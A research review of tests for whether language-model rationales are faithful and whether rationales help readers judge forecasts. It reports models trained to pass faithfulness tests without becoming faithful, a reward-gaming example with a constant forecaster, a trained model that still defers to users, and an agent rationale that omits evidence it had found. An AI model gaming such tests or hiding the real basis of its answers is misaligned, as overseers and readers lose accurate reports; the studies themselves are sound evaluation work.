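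## How far the tests agree, and training models to pass them

A tester who plants a false price knows what the rationale should mention. In most other tests, the right answer isn't known in advance. To check whether those tests work, researchers need rationales whose real basis they already know, and they seldom know the real basis of a language model's rationale.

### Planting the basis of an answer

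One way round this is to decide the basis in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy has Rihanna down as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, so they measured how often each test did:

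$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbf{1}\,[F(u) > F(v)]$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the faithful explanation, $v$ is the unfaithful one and $F$ is the test's score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

They tried seven tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, including simulatability and four of Lanham and colleagues' changes to the reasoning. All seven often failed to beat the random baseline. Tests with a continuous score did better than pass-or-fail tests, perhaps partly because pass-or-fail tests often give both explanations the same mark, which the formula counts as a failure.

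A weakness of the method is that the model may not use the planted fact. In one task, the model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwi. The edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, so the answer is still two, and a model that ignored the edit would get it right. Zaman and Srivastava therefore also examined how reliable the edits were. In the main experiments, they used explanations written to fit the edits rather than the model's own, so the results may not carry over exactly to explanations that a model writes itself.

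A forecasting version would be easy to set up. The tester could train one copy of the central bank model to follow the market price and another to follow inflation, then keep the questions on which both forecast 0.70.

### Reasoning labelled by people

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had experts judge over 1,000 reasoning texts by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two annotators marked each text as faithful or not, looking for signs that the model had argued backwards from a fixed answer, or that the steps did not really connect to the question or the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign.

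The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. More basically, they saw only the text, not the computation. A central bank rationale that copied the price and argued smoothly from inflation would probably have passed as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can only rate plausibility largely applies here, although a visible contradiction is still some evidence that the stated steps did not produce the answer.

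Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods, and a language model that judged the whole text did best overall. Its F1 score was between 65% and 79% on texts by Llama and Qwen, but between 42% and 55% on texts by Gemini. This judge checks for much the same visible signs as the annotators did, so its higher score may be weak evidence that it can detect the real reasons of the model that wrote the text.

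*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reanalysed the labels and found that they are closely tied to whether the answer was right. The table covers 633 texts by Llama and Qwen and shows the chance that each method ranks an unfaithful text as more suspicious than a faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
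|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only that the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Checking that each step follows from earlier ones | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong beat every method except the judge, because 69% of the texts labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Angdembay and colleagues concede that the annotators could plausibly see which answers were wrong, which would have influenced the labels. The 69% also depends on the version of the dataset. The original paper's counts give about 52%, with 185 correct answers that had unfaithful reasoning, compared with 107 in the later release. Labels that change this much between versions are an unreliable standard for judging the methods.

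The result for removing steps is the most striking, because it is well below guessing. That test averages how far the probability of the answer $a$ changes when each of the $T$ steps is deleted:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\bigr|$$

Among correct answers, texts labelled unfaithful had a higher average score (0.405) than those labelled faithful (0.230), although a high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is because a model that can solve a problem will work out the answer again when a step is missing, while an argument built to reach a fixed answer fails more easily.

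They checked this without annotators by taking questions a model had got wrong, adding a hint towards the right answer, and keeping the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal test again ranked the texts the wrong way round, scoring 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is weaker support than it looks because the comparison texts came from problems the model could already solve, where it would be expected to recover from a missing step.

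### Tasks that need the reasoning

If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, its answer must depend on those steps, and a test that finds no dependence is wrong. Researchers usually use long calculations to check tests this way. The tests by Lanham and colleagues and by Jia and Mu passed this check, finding that answers to long calculations depended heavily on the reasoning.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern for the small models, Llama and Qwen. Inserting mistakes detected unfaithful reasoning better in algebra than in the other three subjects for both Llama (66.7%) and Qwen (59.2%). The test did not work best in algebra for GPT-4o mini or Gemini, perhaps because these models needed the written steps less.

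This approach can confirm only that the model used its text, not that the text is complete. A model could need every line of a calculation and still leave out the hint that led it to the answer. The approach is also poorly suited to forecasting. Eternis-Forecaster 32B usually reached the same answer with its reasoning removed, so most of its questions would not qualify.

### Training on one test and scoring on the others

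Without a reliable answer key, researchers can still check whether the tests measure the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* by training models to do well on one test and then scoring them on the others. Their system, FaithMATE, has the model write several chains of thought for each question, scores them with the chosen test, and trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring one or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

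The tests fall into two families. *Contextual* tests change the prompt or the reasoning text, or compare which parts of the prompt mattered for the answer and for the reasoning. *Parametric* tests change the model instead. They train it to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time and check whether its answer changes. For example, suppose a step in the model's reasoning about a health question says that rest improves health. If the model's answer changes after it is trained to forget this fact, the step counts as faithful.

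The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on science and logic questions.

| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| a contextual test | the parametric test | 40 of 48 |
| the parametric test | contextual tests | 47 of 55 |
| a contextual test that changes the reasoning | another test of that kind | 96 of 144 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the parametric test carries over to the other tests more consistently than training on those tests carries over to the parametric one. The counts in the first two rows are nearly the same (83% and 85%), so the evidence for this is mainly the size of the gains. On the science questions, training with filler text produced 83% of the parametric gain from direct training, while training with inserted mistakes produced only about 21%.

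Training on one test transferred worst to another when both tests change the model's reasoning. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. A model trained to react to any change in its reasoning will tend to do well on the inserted-mistake test and badly on the paraphrase test, which requires the answer to stay the same when the reasoning is reworded.

Scores run from −1 to 1, and training raised them by an average of only 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the method. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on the science questions and hardly changed on logic. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the tests is valid, and agreement between the tests would not show that they are. Several tests give higher scores when the answer depends heavily on the written steps, but in Angdembay and colleagues' analysis such dependence was associated with *unfaithful*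 labels.

The parametric test also fits forecasting awkwardly. An article in the prompt reports the fall in inflation, so making the model forget the fall would achieve little. The test might be more useful in a backtest, where the model may have memorised the rate cut.

### Detectors on new kinds of data

A detector trained on one set of examples may fail on another. Angdembay and colleagues produced unfaithful reasoning by giving models the right answer and telling them to argue for it. Probes could tell these texts from genuine solutions in all seven models they tried. These examples were the easiest to produce and detect, but they were the least useful for training. A Llama probe trained on them scored 0.431 on the human-labelled texts with wrong answers, which is worse than guessing, while one trained on the hint cases scored 0.616. For Qwen, the probe trained on the same kind of examples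 scored 0.484, though one trained on hints in logic questions did slightly better than chance.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem across six types of detector, all of which lost at least 0.15 on the same scale when the subject, model or language changed. Over 80% of the inconsistency in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, although the researchers had expected most of it to come from changes of subject, model or language. Combining four runs of a detector removed much of the inconsistency, and the researchers' own detector was barely better than such a combination. A detector developed on exam questions may not work on rationales about interest rates, but running it several times is an easy first improvement.

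### Whether the tests suit self-explanations at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the trouble lies deeper. They argue that tests which alter the input rely on three assumptions that language models violate:

- **The same reasoning gives the same output.** Models can give different answers and explanations when someone runs the same prompt twice.
- **Similar inputs lead to similar decisions.** Deleting a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer need not mean that the deleted material mattered.
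- **Each part of the input contributes separately.** A model may fall back on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after every emotional word has gone.

They propose also judging explanations by what people can do with them. For example, a medical model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

The first two objections are largely about noise, which a tester can measure. When Angdembay and colleagues asked Llama the questions from their hint cases again without the hint, it got 59% of them right, so many of its apparent switches may have been luck. It got only 25% of the questions wrong twice more. Repeating each prompt, as Sarfati and colleagues did, deals with part of this noise. To account for sensitivity to small edits, the tester also needs to try a set of harmless ones. If removing the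 inflation article moves the average central bank forecast by 0.12, while deleting commas and reordering the articles moves it by 0.02 and never by more than 0.05, then the article clearly mattered. If harmless edits often moved the forecast by 0.10, the test would be useless for that model.

Noise baselines don't answer the third objection. Removing overlapping articles in groups helps, as does using real cases instead of artificial edits, but neither removes the model's own knowledge. Sometimes the model's reliance on that knowledge is itself the finding. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can count against an explanation that credits the missing material.

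Their proposal doesn't remove the need to test explanations for faithfulness either. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it".

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Developers can also use a test to train the model, but there are no correct explanations for it to copy. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* points out that the right explanation depends on what the model itself does, which changes during training. Its method rewards explanations for naming factors that influenced the decision and omitting those that didn't. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models (2025)* instead finds the word with the most influence on a prediction and builds an example explanation around it.

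Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's behaviour, much as Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then the same question without it.
2. An observer, which is another language model, reads the first question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the second answer.
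3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, until the observer gets it right or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

Leaving out a small constant, training minimises

$$L = -R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\log\bigl(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r^+$ and $y^+$ are reasoning and an answer that led to a correct prediction, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are ones that led to a wrong prediction. $R$ is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the observer.

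Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made it much more open about cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer caught 12% of the cases where a cue changed the answer before training and 87% after. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to report a cue every time. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model writes that it would normally say yes, but will adjust its answer to match her view. It still defers to the user, which the training was not meant to prevent.

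Gains were much smaller on ordinary variations of a question, at about 2 percentage points, and there were none on a broad set of exam questions. Models trained on cues did not improve on the ordinary variations. The method also largely failed on cues against an answer. On a measure that combines catches and false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that opposed one. A forecaster has to report both kinds of influence, including that of the official who urges patience. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, which Hase and Potts think could be avoided by also rewarding correct answers.

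### When the test becomes the target

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to be consistent across related inputs. They warn that a model might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and recommend combining consistency with the ordinary training objective.

An invented reward for forecasters shows how delicate the balance is. Let $p$ be the forecast, $y$ the outcome, $q$ the forecast on an altered prompt and $\hat{q}$ the observer's prediction of it:

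$$\text{reward} = -(p-y)^2 - \lambda\,\lvert \hat{q}-q \rvert$$

A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 0.5, and explains that it always does so, is perfectly predictable and gets an average reward of −0.25. A useful forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16, whose observer misses by 0.04 on average, gets −0.16 − 0.04λ. If λ is above 2.25, training favours the first forecaster, even though its forecasts are useless.

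A developer can make a model's explanations and behaviour consistent by changing either one to fit the other. Pres and colleagues treat both as legitimate aims. In Hase and Potts's experiments, the model's behaviour changed to fit its explanations, though no one had intended this. On two of four datasets of ordinary variations, the observer's predictions improved just as they would have without seeing the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

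For the central bank model, this could mean that the model stops using the market price, which would make a rationale citing only the news faithful but lower the forecast from 0.70 to 0.52. A buyer who wants a forecast independent of the market might be pleased, but on ForecastBench the baseline models did far worse without prices. A developer should therefore compare forecasts, not just rationales, before and after training.

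Once a model has been trained to pass a test, a good score on that test is weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful. The model may have learned to write sentences that satisfy one observer, or to give answers that change when a reasoning step is removed. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, using a different observer, and including cases where they plant a basis for the forecast, such as a false market price that the model never saw in training.

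## Whether rationales mark good forecasts and help readers

A rationale that fails tests of faithfulness may still be worth reading. People use rationales to judge whether a forecast is good, to improve their own forecasts, and to learn facts or ways of thinking that they would value regardless of the forecast. A rationale can serve one of these purposes without serving the others.

### The case for reasons over numbers

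Some forecasters hold that the reasons for a forecast are often more useful than the probability. A builder who learns only that a rate cut has a 70% chance can do little with it except weigh existing plans. If the rationale also includes the fact that the central bank has cut rates at eight of the ten meetings that followed three months of falling inflation, the builder can check the count, ask whether this meeting is different, and use the same rule next time. Reasons also help people who disagree find the fact they disagree about.

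Rationales also help anyone who combines forecasts, because they can show whether two forecasters relied on separate evidence or on the same market price. Without the reasons, a difference between forecasts can mislead. Bright Line Watch publishes AI forecasts beside those of experts on one page. One company's forecasts there date from 16 June and another's from as late as 27 July, so two numbers may differ only because of news in between.

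Sceptics reply that good reasons take a lot of work, and that a bare number is enough when its source has a good record. Few people read the reasoning behind a weather forecast, for example. AI forecasters now have such a record, since the Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that the best had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Sceptics also suspect that many people ask for reasons because they distrust the forecast. If so, people who think the number was made up may just think the same of the generated reasons. This is a fair objection to prose that nobody can check, but it has less force against a count of past meetings with a link to the source.

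### Sixty reasoning patterns

The largest test of whether rationales indicate good forecasts uses text written by people. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions from a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each forecast had a rationale of at least ten words. For example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, because time was running out and neither side had moved on nuclear weapons.

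They drew up sixty "Explanation Quality Markers", each a short description of a pattern of good or bad reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying a complex situation. GPT-4o scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, for about $400 in total. A statistical method then weighted the patterns to give each rationale a single score.

To allow for hard and easy questions, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the crowd:

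$$\text{accuracy} = (c - y)^2 - (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast, $y$ is the outcome and $c$ is the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts by other people. If the crowd median is 0.60, a forecaster gives 0.70 and the event happens, the result is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, so the forecaster beat the crowd.

The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. Older methods, which mostly count types of words, reached 0.06 and 0.39. The accuracy of a single forecast is harder to predict because luck plays a large part in it, and a sound forecast of 0.10 still looks badly wrong one time in ten. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy (0.19² ≈ 0.04), so a single rationale is a weak guide to how accurate its forecast will be.

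Extreme confidence and a search for confirming evidence were associated with worse forecasts. The strongest sign of a good forecast was a number that matched the rationale. Forecasters discussed causes in 77% of rationales but used statistics or past frequencies in only 19%.

The score was more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy rose by 0.09 between the lowest group and the third lowest. It rose by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three. When applied to forecasters rather than forecasts, the score was still of some use at the higher end, though the largest gain in accuracy was again at the bottom.

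When a forecaster has a track record, it is a better guide than the reasoning score. Accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the reasoning score. The score is therefore most useful for newcomers. For single forecasts, the reasoning score did slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13).

GPT-4o had probably learned the outcomes of these old questions in training, so it may have rated accurate forecasters' rationales more highly. A second dataset largely addresses this concern because its 42,809 rationales are for forecasts of numerical quantities that became known in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended. With weights from the old tournament, the score's correlations with accuracy were 0.16 and 0.46, close to the original results.

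### What human readers reward

In the first dataset, people's ratings of the same rationales were less closely related to accuracy than the reasoning score was. Forecasters in the tournament's last season had used a checklist of good practice to rate some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Across the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the reasoning score. Across forecasters, rather than individual rationales, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

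Readers tended to rate longer rationales higher. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings but almost none with forecast accuracy. Readers also gave too much credit for facts and hardly penalised extreme confidence, although it had the largest weight of any pattern when Karvetski and colleagues predicted accuracy. Readers often disagreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.24.

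The comparison was not quite fair to the human raters, who saw only the text, while GPT-4o also received the probability. The raters could not tell whether the probability fitted the reasons, which was the strongest sign of a good forecast in the set. This probably explains part of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23.

Raters did better in the second dataset, where they judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the reasoning score's 0.16. The reasoning score still correlated more strongly with the accuracy of forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33 for the ratings. Length remained the best single predictor of the helpfulness ratings.

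### Rationales written by agents

These results may not carry over to text written by language models. A person who mentions how often something has happened before has usually looked it up, so the text is a sign of skill and effort. A language model can write in the same style whether or not its forecast is good, and the length of its text depends largely on the prompt. A developer could also train a model to score well on all sixty patterns, which would weaken them as evidence, as training on any test does.

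Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) looked directly at generated rationales in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Their benchmark, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions about events in late 2025 and a frozen collection of web pages that agents can search without seeing later news. The researchers also built an agent that was more accurate than any agent based on a single leading model.

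For each rationale, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten reasoning habits from most to least prominent. The habits come from the training material of the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the human forecasts in the tournament above. The table shows how often four of the habits ranked in the top three, with Brier scores on 1,367 questions.

| | FutureSearch's agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
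|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways the forecast could be wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Unlikely but dramatic events | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Looking for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* gives an example of the first habit. The agent put an 84% chance on Congress passing a temporary funding bill that ran beyond 21 November, which Congress later did. After giving this forecast, the agent listed ways the bill could fail, beginning with a months-long government shutdown.

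FutureSearch does not claim that thinking about failure makes forecasts better, and there are reasons to doubt it. The best agent's rationales follow a fixed template with a section for the strongest arguments against the forecast. The other agents had no such template, so they may have considered the same arguments without writing them down.

The ranking also has only three places per rationale, so one habit can appear more often because another appears less. "Looking for information" was in the top three in 94.3% of Claude's rationales but only 38.0% of the best agent's, which left 56 percentage points for other habits. The three habits at the top of the table gained 46 points in total. Much of the difference could therefore come from a change in how much of the rationale describes the research. The pattern also does not hold among the other agents, since Gemini wrote about ways of being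 wrong less often than GPT-5.4 did but forecast more accurately.

The best agent also had the advantages of averaging several runs, using forecasts on related questions and correcting its probabilities for past errors in calibration. Simply averaging four agents gave a Brier score of 0.125, which accounted for almost half of the improvement over Claude. A test of the habit itself would have to make an agent consider how it could be wrong and keep everything else the same. Liptay and colleagues point out that a prompt may not achieve this, because telling a model to pay attention to something doesn't guarantee that it will.

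### Arguments that change readers' minds

A reader may also change their mind because an argument is well written. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer, and people rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

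Across two sets of questions, arguments against correct answers lowered their average rating by 1.1 to 1.4 points. For example, the correct answer to the radio question was a bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many people share one. Arguments for wrong answers raised their rating by nearly half a point. These arguments contained no new evidence, only possibilities anyone could have thought of. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, which could explain some of the change but is unlikely to explain shifts in opposite directions.

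Arguments in favour of correct answers lowered the ratings of those answers by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that a careful defence of something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. When people read arguments for both sides, ratings of correct answers still fell by about 0.7 points. Forecasts that argue both sides could mislead readers in the same way. If an event has a 97% chance, an equally fluent paragraph against it may move the reader's estimate towards 80%.

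### Forecasting with a model's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the best-known trial of people forecasting with a language model, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the number of flights on a given day and a Bitcoin statistic. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore past frequencies. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

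Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. Without the Bitcoin question, which had a large effect on this comparison, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

The biased assistant's forecasts were much worse than the good one's. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Its forecasts may have helped anyway because many people didn't know the right range, and an answer 50% too high is much better than one ten times too high. Its explanations may also have helped. The trial cannot separate the effects of the forecasts and the explanations, because participants could ask for numbers, reasons or both, and the control group had both a weaker model and no forecasts.

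A much smaller study has a clue. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 77 people forecast questions from Polymarket, some alone and some with one of four models. Ming sorted the people who had a model by how they used it:

| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
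| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Worked through the question with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The models alone averaged 0.055 and the market price scored 0.035. The people who used a model to check their guess did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. This was apparently because they took the model's text as support for what they already believed, which is how one would expect a persuasive rationale to do harm.

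However, Ming assigned people to these groups after watching them work, so differences between the groups may reflect skill rather than the effect of the model. Participants also worked in teams of three, so nine people may represent only a few separate discussions. The market prices were public, and some of the most accurate people may have looked them up.

Another 30 people used a model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 0.149, about the same as people with no model. For them, the benefit of using a model seems to have come from its forecast rather than the discussion. But the retrained model was the weakest of the models, and users disliked it.

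Models can also be readers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that forecasts improved when three different leading models reviewed one another's work, but not when three copies of the same model did. This suggests that another forecaster's work helps mainly when it contains something the reader lacks, though the gain could come from seeing different numbers rather than from the rationales.

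### The same prediction with different explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a rationale by keeping the prediction the same and changing only the text. Its 320 participants saw a short table of facts about a person and GPT-4o's prediction of whether that person would pass a course or had an income above a threshold. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

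The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people were right. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but in a further analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations made people only slightly more likely to follow the prediction, and slowed them down. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, but this difference could be due to chance.

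These readers could learn little from the explanations because the facts were already on the screen. A forecasting rationale often contains facts the reader has never seen, so it could help more.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with about 200 people, in which everyone could read the evidence documents and some also received an explanation. People found the explanations helpful, but the explanations had no effect on confidence or trust. Nearly everyone without an explanation said they had used the documents instead. Links to a forecast's sources, such as hiring figures or an official's speech, may therefore give readers much of the help that a paragraph about those sources would.

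An explanation can also lead readers to make less use of what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared no reasoning, brief reasoning and extensive reasoning from an AI that assessed people on their education and experience. In half of the rounds, participants also knew how well the person's personality fitted. As the title states, showing the reasoning raised trust but led participants to make less use of what only they knew. A local banker who has heard from several employers that they are about to lay off staff could similarly give that knowledge too little weight when reading the central bank forecast.

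A trial on real forecasts could borrow its design from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). That study used logic questions from the US law school entrance test and kept the AI's accuracy at 60%. It gave people the predicted answer alone, or with a generated explanation, an expert's explanation or the probability of each option. In the forecasting trial, one group could see a forecast of 0.70 alone, another the same forecast with links to the three articles, and a third the forecast with its full rationale. Everyone would give a probability before and after seeing the forecast, and their Brier scores would show whether the added text made their answers more accurate or only changed them.

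### When readers need a faithful rationale

An unfaithful rationale can often still give readers useful facts. The hiring figures are informative even if the central bank model copied its forecast from the market price. But traders have probably seen those figures too, so the figures are a weak reason to forecast above that price.

A rationale can help readers even when it contradicts the forecast. FutureSearch reports rare cases in BTF-2 where an agent worked out the right answer and then gave a probability that contradicted its analysis. The analysis evidently did not determine the probability, but a reader who noticed the contradiction could trust the analysis and correct the forecast.

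Faithfulness matters more to someone looking for a mistake in how the agent reached its number. In October 2025, agents forecast whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike before the end of the year that lasted at least a week. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 72%, and its rationale relied heavily on the union president's warning that the next stage would be "total". The rationale left out his statement that the union would first meet to decide whether to go ahead, although the agent had noted this during its research. The best agent treated the threat as bargaining and gave 30%. No new strike took place.

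If Claude's rationale is faithful, anyone who knows how unions negotiate can see its weakness and lower the forecast. But correcting the argument may not fix the forecast if the number came from somewhere else. A tester could check whether the forecast depended on the warning by removing the warning and running the agent again, because the web pages in BTF-2 are frozen.

Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Claude's worst forecasts for such errors and found significant ones in 24. They did not examine forecasts that turned out well, so the review can't show how often a good forecast rested on bad reasons.

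The same agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling bill by the end of 2025. The bill had stalled repeatedly, but Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, COP30, and the government wanted an achievement to present there. The rationale did not mention the summit, and none of the 17 searches in the agent's research log looked for it. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. A reader who noticed the omission could have raised the forecast. But in a second run the agent found information about the summit and still gave only 35%, so the reader would have been wrong to assume that knowing about it would have raised the agent's own forecast much.
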